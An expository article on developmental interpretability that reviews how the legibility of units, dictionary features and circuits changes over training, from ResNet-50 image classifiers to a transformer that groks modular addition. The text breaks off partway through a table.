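# How the legibility of a neural network's internal features changes during training

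## What legibility means and how it is tracked during training

A neural network is a large collection of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure adjusts bit by bit until the network does some task well. Engineers design the procedure, but they do not choose what the weights come to encode (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network has learned by studying its internals as well as its outputs, and most of this research begins after training ends.

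A smaller line of work examines the same network repeatedly as it trains. In *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, Kendiukhov (2025) compares this to embryology, and the usual approach of studying a network after training to anatomy. Such work can show whether a network is more legible at some stages than at others. Legibility here means how accurately a person or a tool can describe what an internal part of the network responds to and what it does. The results so far conflict, in good part because experimenters measure different things under the same name.

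### The parts of a network, and its saved copies

Each layer of a network computes a list of numbers, called activations, from the list before it. Activations change with every input, whereas the weights stay fixed once training stops. A unit is one position in the list, either a single neuron or, in an image network, a single channel, which applies the same detector at every place in the picture. Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up a starting vector for each token in a table of embeddings, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its result to a running total called the residual stream, where many of the measurements below are made.

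A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is French". The network usually represents it as a direction in the activations, meaning a fixed pattern across many units. A circuit is a set of connected parts that carry out an identifiable computation. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Evan Hubinger, 2019) describes a circuit that Olah's interpretability team at OpenAI found in many image networks. One part detects dogs facing left, another detects dogs facing right, and a later part merges the two.

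Each training step runs a batch of examples through the network, computes a loss (a number for how wrong the outputs were) and adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers it. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. Image classifiers usually train for many epochs. Large language models see most of their text only once or a few times, so their developers count steps or tokens instead. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one step, and a series of checkpoints lets researchers run the same test on a network at different points in its training.

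That requires saved copies of the model from during training, which most companies do not publish. Researchers most often use Pythia, a family of language models released in 2023 by the non-profit EleutherAI. Each model comes with 154 checkpoints, saved at step 0 (before any training), at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then at every thousandth step up to 143,000. A step covers about two million tokens, so the later checkpoints are about two billion tokens apart, and a change that takes fewer tokens than that will look instantaneous. PolyPythias, from 2025, added nine new training runs at each of five small model sizes, so that researchers can tell a regular stage of development from a chance feature of one run. The Allen Institute for AI publishes intermediate checkpoints of its OLMo models along with the data and code, and with OLMo 3, in late 2025, it extended this to the fine-tuning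 stages after pretraining. Two other 2025 releases, Hugging Face's SmolLM3 and the Swiss public model Apertus, also include intermediate checkpoints.

### Superposition, and three tools for working around it

The most obvious way to interpret a network, one unit at a time, often fails, and a very small example shows why.

Suppose a layer has two units and the network needs to represent three properties of a passage: that it is French, that it is computer code, that it is legal prose. Two units cannot give each property a unit of its own. They can give each a direction, with the three directions 120 degrees apart:

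- French: (1, 0)
- code: (−0.5, 0.87)
- legal: (−0.5, −0.87)

A passage of code with strength 2 then produces the activations (−1, 1.73). Multiplying the activations by a property's direction, entry by entry, and adding the results gives a reading of that property's strength. The readings here are 2 for code, −1 for French and −1 for legal, which are exactly right once negative values are set to zero. Code with French comments, with each property at strength 1, produces the activations (0.5, 0.87). The readings are 0.5 for French, 0.5 for code and −1 for legal, so the correct two properties appear at half their true strength. If all three properties occur together at equal strength, their directions cancel and both activations are zero.

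So a network can store more features than it has dimensions, as long as few of them are active at once. It does this by letting the features' directions overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap makes single units harder to interpret. In the example, the second unit goes up for code and down for legal prose, and the first moves for all three properties. Units like these, which respond to several unrelated things, are called polysemantic, while a unit that responds to only one thing is called monosemantic.

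The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the standard attempt to undo superposition. It is a second, separate network that takes an activation vector $x$ and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list $z$ is much longer than $x$ and mostly zeros, and each of its entries is the strength of one dictionary feature. The columns of $W_{dec}$ are the decoder directions, the vectors that those features add back. Training the SAE means minimizing

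$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

where the first term penalizes poor reconstruction and the second penalizes the total strength in $z$. A common variant, TopK, drops the second term and simply keeps the $k$ largest entries of $z$.

Suppose the toy layer has an SAE whose three dictionary features are the three directions above, with biases at zero. The passage of code yields $z$ = (0, 2, 0). The reconstruction is perfect, the penalty is $2\lambda$, and a reader sees one active entry, "code", where the raw units showed two numbers with no obvious meaning. The mixed passage yields $z$ = (0.5, 0.5, 0), so the right features are active, but the SAE reconstructs only half the vector.

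In practice, the SAE has to find the directions itself, and it can reconstruct activations well without doing so. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with some features common and most rare. Four SAE designs each accounted for about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and TopK, the best, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions belonged to the most frequent features. Each newly fitted SAE also numbers its features differently, which complicates comparisons between checkpoints. Researchers address this with crosscoders, which are single dictionaries fitted to several checkpoints at once.

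A linear probe requires fewer resources but answers a narrower question. The experimenter chooses a property in advance, collects labeled activations, and fits a simple classifier, such as $p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$, where $\sigma$ converts the result to a probability. If the classifier does well on new examples, the activations contain the information in an easily read form. As Kendiukhov stresses, that does not establish that the network uses the information, and a strong enough probe may compute the property itself. High accuracy also doesn't establish that the network learned anything. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, probed the residual stream of the billion-parameter Pythia model on a set of text-classification tasks and got 94% accuracy. Probing the same model at step 0, when its weights were still random, gave 84%.

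Ablation tests whether a network uses a part by setting that part to zero, or replacing its value with one from another input, and checking how the network's behavior changes. Setting the toy layer's first unit to zero eliminates the reading for French and weakens the reading for code from 2 to 1.5, which shows how ablating a single unit can disturb several features under superposition. The reverse operation, activation patching, copies a part's activation from one input to another. For example, an experimenter can store a part's activation while the model processes a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, then insert it while the model processes one about the Colosseum. If the predicted city changes from Rome to Paris, that part has a causal role in supplying the location.

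### Four things that go by the name of legibility

With these tools, researchers have measured at least four different properties and called all of them interpretability, or something close to it.

*Unit legibility* is the oldest sense of the term. To assess it, a researcher collects the inputs that activate a unit most strongly, writes a description of them ("curved edges", "French text") and checks how well the description fits the unit. A common proxy is selectivity, which is how much more strongly the unit responds to one class or concept than to the rest.

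*Dictionary legibility* is the same property applied to an SAE's features. It depends on whether a dictionary can split the activations into parts that each have an accurate description and whose sum still reproduces the activations.

*Algorithmic legibility* is more demanding. A researcher writes out the steps of the computation a circuit performs, uses them to predict what will happen when a given part is removed, and tests the prediction by ablating that part.

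*Durability* concerns time directly. An explanation is durable if it was correct at one checkpoint and is still correct at later ones.

The legibility of individual units can change without a matching change in the legibility of the features a dictionary recovers. For example, the two-unit layer might represent only French and code early in training, with one unit for each, so that unit legibility is perfect. If the network later learns to recognize legal prose as well, the directions spread out to make room and both units become polysemantic. Unit legibility then drops sharply over training because the network has learned another feature, but a three-entry dictionary can still be used to identify all three.

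Algorithmic legibility and durability also don't always occur together. Kendiukhov describes research on the circuits that models form when they learn new facts during continued pretraining. At first the circuit is rough and inefficient, and its connections change quickly. After a turning point the layout settles, and further training mostly refines the computation within it. A researcher could trace the early circuit with complete accuracy and confirm it by ablation, but the description would soon be out of date. Conversely, the description "this feature fires on the word *papers*" might remain true throughout training without explaining anything about what the network computes.

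### Good scores on untrained networks

That last kind of feature causes the main measurement problem in this area. A modern dictionary has tens of thousands of entries, so researchers have a language model grade them. The model reads passages on which a feature is active and writes a short explanation. A model then uses the explanation to predict which new examples activate the feature. In "detection" scoring, it judges whole passages. In "fuzzing", it judges whether the highlighted tokens within a passage are the right ones. More accurate judgments give a higher score, and researchers have often treated a high average score as evidence that the SAE found something real in the network.

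Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked what happens when there is nothing learned to find. They took Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and fitted SAEs to five versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model;
- the model at step 0, before any learning;
- the trained model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
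- the same, but with the trained input and output embeddings left in place;
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise for each token, so that no word had a consistent starting vector.

The SAEs were TopK SAEs with $k$ = 32 and dictionaries 64 times as wide as the activations, and each was trained on 100 million tokens of web text. The team sampled 100 features from each SAE, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model explained them and graded the explanations by fuzzing. The score was the AUROC, the probability that the grader ranks a true example above a false one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

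The control scored poorly, as intended. Across model sizes and layers, the randomized models' scores were much closer to the trained model's than to the control's, and the usual reconstruction metrics broadly followed the same pattern. The pattern held for two of the models when SAEs were fitted on a billion tokens instead of 100 million. On the billion-parameter model, a deliberately tiny dictionary reconstructed the activations much worse but still got similar interpretability scores.

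A random network's features seem to be explainable partly because of structure in the text. Each word enters the model as the same vector every time, and random layers scramble that vector in the same way every time, so a dictionary can pick out individual words at almost any depth. Heap and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model. If the input is a sparse mixture of features, $x = Dz$ plus noise, then multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives $Wx = WDz$ plus noise, which is again a sparse mixture of the same features along new directions. Their toy experiments suggest that random layers may even sharpen this sparse structure. They leave open whether preserving or sharpening it matters more in real transformers.

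At step 0 of the largest model, for example, a layer 12 feature fires on the word "trainers", whether it means coaches, running shoes or medical simulators. In the trained model, a layer 8 feature fires on phrases about economic development. The team computed the entropy of each feature's activity over the vocabulary, which is low when a feature fires on one token and high when it fires on many. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models but tended to stay low in the randomized ones. Single-token features are also the easiest to explain, so they raise the average score.

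Karvonen and colleagues partly answered the paper with a similar comparison on the billion-parameter Pythia model. Under detection scoring, the trained model scored only slightly higher than the random one, but it did clearly better on most metrics that use labelled concepts. The random model scored higher on one metric, which measures how much a probe's accuracy changes when the experimenter ablates selected features. Karvonen and colleagues warn against reading much into that result, because the random model's probes start from lower accuracy. The same caution seems right for any metric of relative change plotted across checkpoints, since the baseline also changes during training.

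Other measures separate learned structure from the rest more sharply. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) fitted 96 SAEs to one layer of GPT-2, changing only the random seed. On average, a feature from one SAE reappeared in another about 75% of the time. With a randomly initialized GPT-2, detection scores could again be high, but the features did not recur from seed to seed. This is stability across SAEs of a single checkpoint, not durability across checkpoints. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) skips SAEs and searches the raw activation dimensions. On that test, the trained Qwen 3.5-4B model scored 0.801 and a random copy 0.608, with similar gaps for Gemma and Mistral models.

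Some of the inflation in interpretability scores comes from the sparse autoencoder (SAE), regardless of the network. Korznikov and colleagues used a fully trained language model but forced the SAE's decoder directions to stay close to their random starting values. This SAE's interpretability score was 0.87, compared with 0.90 for an unrestricted SAE.

Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained models, and the follow-ups suggest that SAEs do find something extra. But when comparing checkpoints, a high interpretability score at step 1,000 means little without the score at step 0, and a curve that starts high and stays flat may fail to show most of what the network learned. It helps to report a second measure alongside the score, such as token entropy or the effect of ablating the features.

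### Young and simple, or mature and finished?

Two expectations about timing compete in this field, and both are reasonable on their face.

One view is that networks should be most legible early in training, when they have learned only a few simple things and have faced little pressure to pack unrelated features into the same units. If this is right, unit legibility should peak early and decline as the network learns more. The other view is that early networks are hard to read because their mechanisms are incomplete and tangled up with temporary ones that training will later remove. Clean parts would then appear only once the mechanisms are complete, so ablations should give clearer results late in training, and explanations written early should stop being accurate.

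The second expectation is related to a well-known curve that Chris Olah used to draw, which plots interpretability against the strength of the model. Hubinger described it in a 2019 post, warning that the post was Hubinger's own interpretation of Olah's views. The curve starts high because very simple models, such as linear regression, have coefficients that anyone can read. It then drops, which Olah explained by saying that middling models lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use confused approximations instead. Stronger models have crisper concepts, so the curve rises again. Olah's example was that InceptionV1, an image classifier, is easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet. Olah expected the curve to fall again around human-level performance, as models begin to use concepts that are still crisp but alien to people. Hubinger suspected that this final drop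 was an artifact of relying on unaided human readers.

This curve may not describe a training run, even though a network gets stronger as it trains. Its horizontal axis is capability, and both of Olah's image networks were fully trained. The proposed cause of the valley doesn't carry over easily either. Olah attributes the confusion of a weak finished model to its small size. A large network at an early checkpoint is just as weak on its task, but it already has its full capacity and isn't using it yet. The curve doesn't show whether its concepts are confused in the same way or just few and simple.

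## Image classifiers: units are easiest to read after the first epoch

Image classifiers are good for checking whether a large network's early concepts are clear or confused, because anyone can look at the pictures that activate a unit and judge whether they have something in common. Two studies tracked ResNet-50, an image classifier, as it trained on ImageNet, a set of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. One measured how easy the units were to understand, and the other how strongly each unit favoured a single class. Both measures rose sharply during the first epoch, then fell in much of the network.

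ResNet-50 has 50 layers, most of them in four successive modules. Skip connections add the input of each small block of layers to its output, so information from early layers can reach late ones with little change. A unit's activation here is the channel's average over all positions in the image.

### Scoring units without human readers

Methods from psychology can directly test how legible a unit is. A participant sees nine images that activate the unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly. The participant then sees two new images, one from each extreme, and must pick the one that activates the unit more. If the unit detects something recognizable, such as wheels, the choice is easy. If the images that activate it strongly have no visible theme, the participant can only guess, and will be right half the time. Such tests are expensive, and an earlier study spent at least $12,000 to cover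 767 units in nine networks.

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participant with a program. It relies on DreamSim, a model that rates how alike two images look and that its developers tuned to human judgments. Let $s(q, E)$ be the average similarity between a new image $q$ and a set of example images $E$. Call the strongly activating examples $E^+$ and the weakly activating ones $E^-$, and label the two new images $q^+$ and $q^-$ in the same way. The program computes

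$$\Delta_+ = s(q^+, E^+) - s(q^+, E^-), \qquad \Delta_- = s(q^-, E^+) - s(q^-, E^-)$$

$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(\Delta_+ - \Delta_-)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ again converts a number to a probability, and $p$ is the estimated chance of choosing correctly. The machine interpretability score (MIS) of a unit is the average of $p$ over 20 such tasks with different images.

Suppose $q^+$ has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong examples and 0.3 to the weak ones, while $q^-$ has similarities of 0.35 and 0.45. Then $\Delta_+$ is 0.3, $\Delta_-$ is −0.1, and the difference is 0.4. The constant $\alpha$, which the paper sets to 0.16, controls how far a given difference moves $p$ from 0.5. Dividing the difference by 0.16 gives $p = \sigma(2.5)$, or about 0.92. Dividing fits the published scores much better than multiplying, which could never bring $p$ above 0.66 because similarities lie between −1 and 1.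 For a unit with no visible theme, all four similarities would be about equal and $p$ would be close to 0.5.

Zimmermann and colleagues first compared the MIS with the existing human results, in which about 30 people had judged each unit, and found a correlation of 0.80 across units. A simulation of the noise in 30 yes-or-no answers per unit showed that the highest correlation any automatic score could reach was about 0.82. They then used the MIS to make predictions about units that nobody had rated. In each of two networks, GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50, they picked the 42 units with the highest MIS and the 42 with the lowest, and recruited 236 people online to do the original task. People did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones, with randomly chosen units in between. The correlation on this new data was 0.85.

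This is strong evidence for the score, but only on fully trained networks. After one epoch, DreamSim might rate a unit's images as similar when people would not, or the reverse. The score also covers only the extremes of a unit's behaviour, because it uses the 200 most and 200 least activating images in the training set. A unit that responds strongly to wheels and moderately to a jumble of other things could still score very well.

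### The peak and the decline

Zimmermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for 100 epochs and computed the average MIS of its units after each epoch. The untrained network already scored above chance, much as language models with random weights do well on automated interpretability tests. The untrained ResNet's units depended heavily on colour, and images that share a colour look somewhat alike. After one epoch, the average jumped to about 0.93. It then declined over the rest of training while classification accuracy rose.

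At that peak, after a single pass through its data, a ResNet-50 was easier to read by this measure than any of the 835 finished image networks the same team scored. Those networks' averages, taken over every unit outside the first and last layers, ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91.

The gain in the first epoch tended to grow with depth, and layers near the input did not improve at all. The early peak therefore comes mostly from units deep in the network, where finished models represent objects, and not from edge and colour detectors forming near the input.

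Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that units are easiest to read early because a new network can reduce its errors fastest by learning very simple detectors, such as those for colours and basic shapes. These features are weakly informative about the class. An image containing blue, for example, is more likely to show a fish. In their account, people understand such detectors at a glance, but training later replaces them with more complex ones that are harder to put into words. The team shows the images that most strongly activate five units after the first epoch and after the last. The early images share an obvious visual property, and the late ones are less clear-cut. However, the team picked those units because their scores had dropped sharply, so they illustrate the hypothesis but don't test it.

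Superposition is another possible explanation for the decline. The MIS falls when the images that most activate a unit become less alike, which can happen because the unit has come to detect one subtle feature or because it now responds to several simple ones. A side experiment in the same paper suggests that superposition plays some part. In one layer of a finished ResNet-50, the raw units had an average MIS of 0.854, while the features of a sparse autoencoder with ten times as many entries reached 0.922. In a GoogLeNet layer whose units already averaged 0.912, autoencoders helped little. The experiment covered only finished networks, but fitting autoencoders to the epoch-1 and epoch-100 checkpoints of one run would show how much of the decline they can reverse.

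### Accuracy and legibility across 835 networks

Within the training run, accuracy and MIS were strongly anticorrelated when the first data points were excluded. That alone means little, because any two quantities that drift in opposite directions over 100 epochs will be anticorrelated. Comparing the 835 finished models, which differ in design and training data, is more informative. The correlation between their ImageNet accuracy and average MIS was between −0.5 and −0.6, depending on the statistic.

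The relationship between accuracy and legibility is loose. GoogLeNet, the most legible network in the ranking, classifies 69% of ImageNet images correctly and has an average MIS of 0.908. One ResNet-50 variant is almost as legible, with an MIS of 0.901, and classifies 81% correctly. CAFormer, a more recent model, classifies 88% correctly and scores 0.864. The most legible units score around 0.95 in every network. Most of the difference between networks comes from their least legible units, and in the most uneven networks a distinct group of units scores only slightly above chance. A lower average can therefore mean that a minority of units has become unreadable while the rest have stayed just as clear.

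GoogLeNet is another name for InceptionV1, Chris Olah's example of a legible network. The downward trend among these 835 models fits only the last part of Olah's curve, where it falls. The trend also resembles what happened within the single training run, but the cause may differ, because a fully trained GoogLeNet and a half-trained ResNet-50 can have the same accuracy for different reasons.

### From colour to category

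If simple detectors come first, the kind of similarity that makes a unit predictable should change during training. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, checked this on a ResNet-50 and CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten categories. They also automated the choice between two images, but with three separate definitions of similarity. The first compared only average colour, the second used a learned measure of perceptual structure, and the third depended only on whether two pictures belonged to the same category.

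In the untrained network, colour was a good guide to which images would activate a unit, but in the trained network, category labels predicted the units' responses better. A single legibility score could easily miss this shift from colour to category, since a unit that responds to green pictures and one that responds to frogs may be equally predictable.

Klindt and colleagues also grouped similar activation patterns into clusters and treated the centre of each cluster as a direction. These directions were easier to predict than single units even before training, so the advantage may come partly from the structure of the data.

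This comparison has only two time points, so it supports a progression from simple to complex features but doesn't show when the change occurs. The drop in MIS after the first epoch fits this progression, but the link between the two findings is an inference. A more direct test would score the units of one network separately for colour, structure and category after every epoch.

### Class selectivity rises and falls

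Image networks contain many units that respond mainly to one class, even in early layers. Earlier experiments had removed such units from trained networks with little effect, so *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) investigates why networks learn them.

Their measure is the class selectivity index. For each unit, they average its activation over the images of each class. If $\mu_{max}$ is the highest of these class averages and $\mu_{-max}$ is the mean response to all the other classes, then

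$$SI = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max} + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A unit that averages 0.9 on its favourite class and 0.3 on the rest has an index of (0.9 − 0.3) / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.5. A unit that responds to one class only has an index of 1, and a unit that responds equally to every class has an index of 0.

Selectivity is an imperfect measure of legibility. A unit that detects vertical edges is easy to describe, but its selectivity index would be 0 if it were equally active for all 1,000 classes. A unit might also favour one class because of a subtle combination of cues that nobody can name.

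The team trained ten ResNet-50s for 90 epochs each and computed the selectivity index at every epoch. Average selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch in all four modules, which the team numbers 4 to 7. In modules 4, 5 and 6, it then dropped quickly over the next few epochs and slowly leveled off, at about 0.2–0.3 in modules 4 and 5 and 0.4 in module 6. In module 7, the last one, it stayed high and settled at about 0.7.

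During the first epoch, the team saved the network after every 1,000 batches of 128 images. Selectivity had already risen after 2,000 batches, about a fifth of the way through the epoch. Checkpoints saved only at the end of each epoch would show a peak at the first one but not when the rise began.

In ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, which have fewer layers and a quarter as many channels in each module, only modules 6 and 7 showed the early rise. Ranadive and colleagues suggest that the smaller depth and width may be responsible. All three designs ended at about the same stable values.

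Selectivity and the MIS both peak early in ResNet-50, but they measure different things. Selectivity in the last module stays high throughout training, yet the convolutional layers where Zimmermann and colleagues found the largest falls in MIS include one from that module. Units there can keep responding selectively to a class while the images that activate them most become harder to summarise.

### Are the readable units the important ones?

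Ranadive and colleagues tested in two ways whether a unit with an obvious meaning matters to the network, and the results support different answers.

The first test was ablation. At several epochs, they set a module's channels to zero one by one, starting with the most class-selective, and recorded how quickly accuracy fell. They then repeated this in random order. Because accuracy is much lower early in training, they rescaled it at each epoch to make the curves comparable. A smaller area under the curve means that accuracy fell sooner and the removed units mattered more.

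In modules 4 and 6, removing selective units did more damage in the early epochs, when these units were most common, than later on, whereas the damage from removing random units hardly changed. The trend was less clear in module 5. But in all three modules, random removal did more damage than selective removal at every epoch, so even at the height of the spike, selective units were less important to the network's current answers than randomly chosen ones. Module 7 was the exception, with selective removal doing more damage than random removal throughout training.

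One reason may be that removing a unit devoted to one class out of 1,000 can do only limited harm. Ranadive and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing class-selective units reduced accuracy on some classes and raised it on others, leaving overall accuracy about the same. Removing a unit that contributes a little to hundreds of classes does more harm, and the role of such a unit is also harder to describe.

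The second test asked whether the network needs selective units in order to learn. The team added a penalty to the training loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

Here $\mu_{SI}$ is the average selectivity index in the chosen modules, and $\alpha$ is a constant unrelated to the one in the MIS. With $\alpha = -20$, the network pays 20 times its average selectivity. They applied this to modules 4, 5 and 6 and varied the period:

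- With the penalty on from epoch 0, before any training, the spike disappeared and accuracy was clearly lower, on both training and validation images. It had not recovered after 60 epochs.
- With the penalty on from epoch 5, after the spike, the network did almost as well as an ordinary one.
- Starting at epoch 1, 2, 3 or 4 was also nearly harmless.
- With the penalty on for only the first four epochs, the network caught up by about epoch 20.

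Starting one epoch later avoided the damage, so Ranadive and colleagues conclude that selectivity matters most in the first epoch. To look for an explanation, they used centered kernel alignment, a measure that is high when two layers arrange the same images in a similar way. Early and late modules were very similar in the first few epochs and then diverged, which they tentatively interpret as a sign that the young network is close to linear. Late layers might then reuse class information that reaches them from early layers through the skip connections, and quickly reach a crude solution. As the layers specialize, the early ones would no longer need to carry that information. The similarity fits this explanation but does not establish that late layers actually use the early selective units.

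The penalty is also large enough that it could disrupt early learning for reasons other than the loss of useful units. If average selectivity is 0.4, it adds 8 to the loss, while a network that guesses evenly among 1,000 classes has a classification loss of about 6.9. The penalty's size can't be the whole explanation, because the same penalty did little harm from epoch 1 onward, but a network may be harder to disrupt after an epoch of training. Rewarding selectivity in the early epochs also hurt accuracy, even with much weaker settings, so early learning seems to be sensitive to interference in either direction.

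The recovery by epoch 20 also weakens the strongest form of Ranadive and colleagues' claim, that early selectivity is necessary for successful training. A network that went without it for four epochs still reached normal accuracy once the penalty was removed. It may have developed selective units late, or reached that accuracy without them. It is safer to conclude that suppressing selectivity from the start slows learning, and that continuing to suppress it does lasting harm.

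Ablation at epoch 1 shows that the readable units in the first three modules are less important than average to the network at that point, but the penalty results suggest that their presence helps later learning. A person who explained only the clearest units in the epoch-1 checkpoint would learn something about how the network gets started, but would miss much of what produces its answers.

### Longer training and newer architectures

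More recent work casts some doubt on the idea that units keep getting harder to read. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) scores units by "clarity", which is high when the images that activate a unit most share a theme. The team converts each of these images (or a cropped part of it) to a vector with a large pretrained vision model, then averages the similarity between every pair. In user studies, the team's measures correlated with human judgments at above 0.74.

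They got opposite results about training length from two comparisons. Among published ImageNet models, the more extensively trained of two ResNet-50s had clearer units in its penultimate layer. It had also learned more specific concepts. The older model had a "mop-like" unit that it used both for mops and for the Komondor, a dog with a coat of white cords, while the newer model had a separate concept for the dog. But when the team trained several networks on a small subset of ImageNet and measured clarity along the way, it usually fell:

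| Clarity (%) after epoch | 39 | 79 | 199 | 359 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 45.7 | 44.8 | 43.8 | 43.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 51.2 | 43.5 | 46.6 | – |
| VGG-13 | 42.2 | 41.8 | 42.2 | 42.6 |
| VGG-13 with batch normalization | 36.4 | 35.2 | 34.0 | 33.8 |

Dreyer and colleagues suggest that networks may memorize a small dataset and generalize from a large one, with different effects on their units. The comparison of published models is also limited because two training recipes can differ in more than length. The second experiment follows the same networks over time, so it is better evidence about training itself, but its effects are small and one of the four networks shows no decline. Its first measurement is at epoch 39, far too late to catch a peak at epoch 1. Adding a penalty on the size of activations raised the clarity of ResNet-34 from 45.0% to 60.2%, so how a network is trained can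 have a much larger effect than when its units are examined.

All of the training curves so far come from convolutional networks. Many newer image models are vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. Dreyer and colleagues found that the units of trained vision transformers were generally less clear than those of ResNets. They attribute this to the fact that vision transformers often lack ReLU, which in a ResNet lets a high activation indicate that one particular pattern is present. If they are right, a vision transformer's units may have less legibility to lose, and its curve could look quite different.

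Two 2026 studies of vision transformers address parts of this question, but neither repeats the ResNet-50 measurements. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) tracked sparse autoencoder features across epochs and layers, using the summary token, an extra vector that collects information about the whole picture. To decide whether a feature from one checkpoint exists in another, they compared its ranking of a set of images with the ranking at the other checkpoint. They got the second ranking in two ways, by applying the old autoencoder to the new activations and by finding the best match in a freshly fitted autoencoder, and kept the higher score.

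Features often migrated, meaning that the layer where they were easiest to detect changed. Most of these moves happened early in training, and more were toward the input than away from it. Deeper layers settled sooner and more firmly than shallow ones. Features again changed most early in training, but this is evidence about their durability rather than their legibility. Järve and colleagues point out that a feature in their sense need not have a simple human label, so a stable feature could be unreadable throughout training.

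*Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* (2026) tested vision transformers on ImageNet-100, a 100-class version of ImageNet, with a training method that encourages neighbouring units to behave alike. The parts with a causal effect on the answers became more concentrated, but single units did not become more monosemantic. Importance and legibility again did not change together, though this comparison was between training methods instead of epochs. The paper's measure of monosemanticity uses the 100 classes as the possible concepts, so, like the selectivity index, it could miss a unit that cleanly detects a texture found in many classes.

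## Modular addition: a readable algorithm that finishes forming late

The ResNet-50 results are about single units. Algorithmic legibility requires a tested account of a whole computation, and it can develop on a different timetable. The most thoroughly studied case is a small transformer that learned modular addition. It reached perfect training accuracy within about 1,400 steps by memorizing the examples. The algorithm it ended up using formed over the next 8,000 steps and was cleanest some time after that.

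### Grokking

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, like the hours on a clock. With a modulus of 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112, and 50 + 70 gives 7, because 120 is 7 more than 113. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, so researchers can test a network on all of them.

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on a random 30% of these questions, about 3,800 pairs, and tested it on the rest. Training accuracy soon reached 100% while test accuracy stayed low, which normally suggests that the network has overfitted and more training won't help. But after about 10,000 steps, test accuracy climbed quickly to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues, who first described this delayed jump in 2022, called it grokking.

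Each step used the whole training set, so a step here is also an epoch, and the network trained on every pair 40,000 times. Training also included strong weight decay, which constantly pulls every weight toward zero. The network did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularization (a pressure toward simpler solutions). With enough training data, training and test loss fell together, without a delay.

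### How the network adds

The trained network adds by rotation. Each number $a$ corresponds to a point on a circle at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ and $k$ is a whole number called the frequency. At frequency 14, the 113 numbers wind around the circle 14 times. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and sums that differ by 113 land on the same point because their angles differ by a whole number of turns.

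Nanda and colleagues describe the algorithm in four steps:

1. The embedding table turns $a$ and $b$ into the values $\cos(w_k a)$, $\sin(w_k a)$, $\cos(w_k b)$ and $\sin(w_k b)$ for a few frequencies.
2. The middle of the network combines these values into the position of the sum. If $x = w_k a$ and $y = w_k b$ are the two angles, it uses two identities from school trigonometry:
$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\,\cos y - \sin x\,\sin y$$
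$$\sin(x+y) = \sin x\,\cos y + \cos x\,\sin y$$
3. The readout, the final matrix that turns hidden values into scores, compares that position with the angle $z = w_k c$ of every candidate answer $c$. The result is $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is correct:
$$\cos(x+y-z) = \cos(x+y)\,\cos z + \sin(x+y)\,\sin z$$
4. The readout also adds up the results for the different frequencies, and the candidate with the highest total is the answer.

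Step 2 is the difficult one because it needs products, and a network mostly computes weighted sums. Attention, the component of a transformer that moves information between tokens, provides some of these products. An attention head assigns a weight to each earlier token and multiplies that weight by values it reads from the token. If the weights and the values are both waves at the same frequency, the output contains products of waves. Two of this network's four heads work roughly this way, and the other two make the waves stronger.

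The trained network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With all five weighted equally, four of the candidate answers to 50 + 70 score as follows.

| Frequency | Candidate 7 | Candidate 8 | Candidate 15 | Candidate 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.99 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1.00 | −0.65 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.97 | −0.42 | −0.65 |
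| Total | 5.0 | −2.0 | 1.4 | 2.6 |

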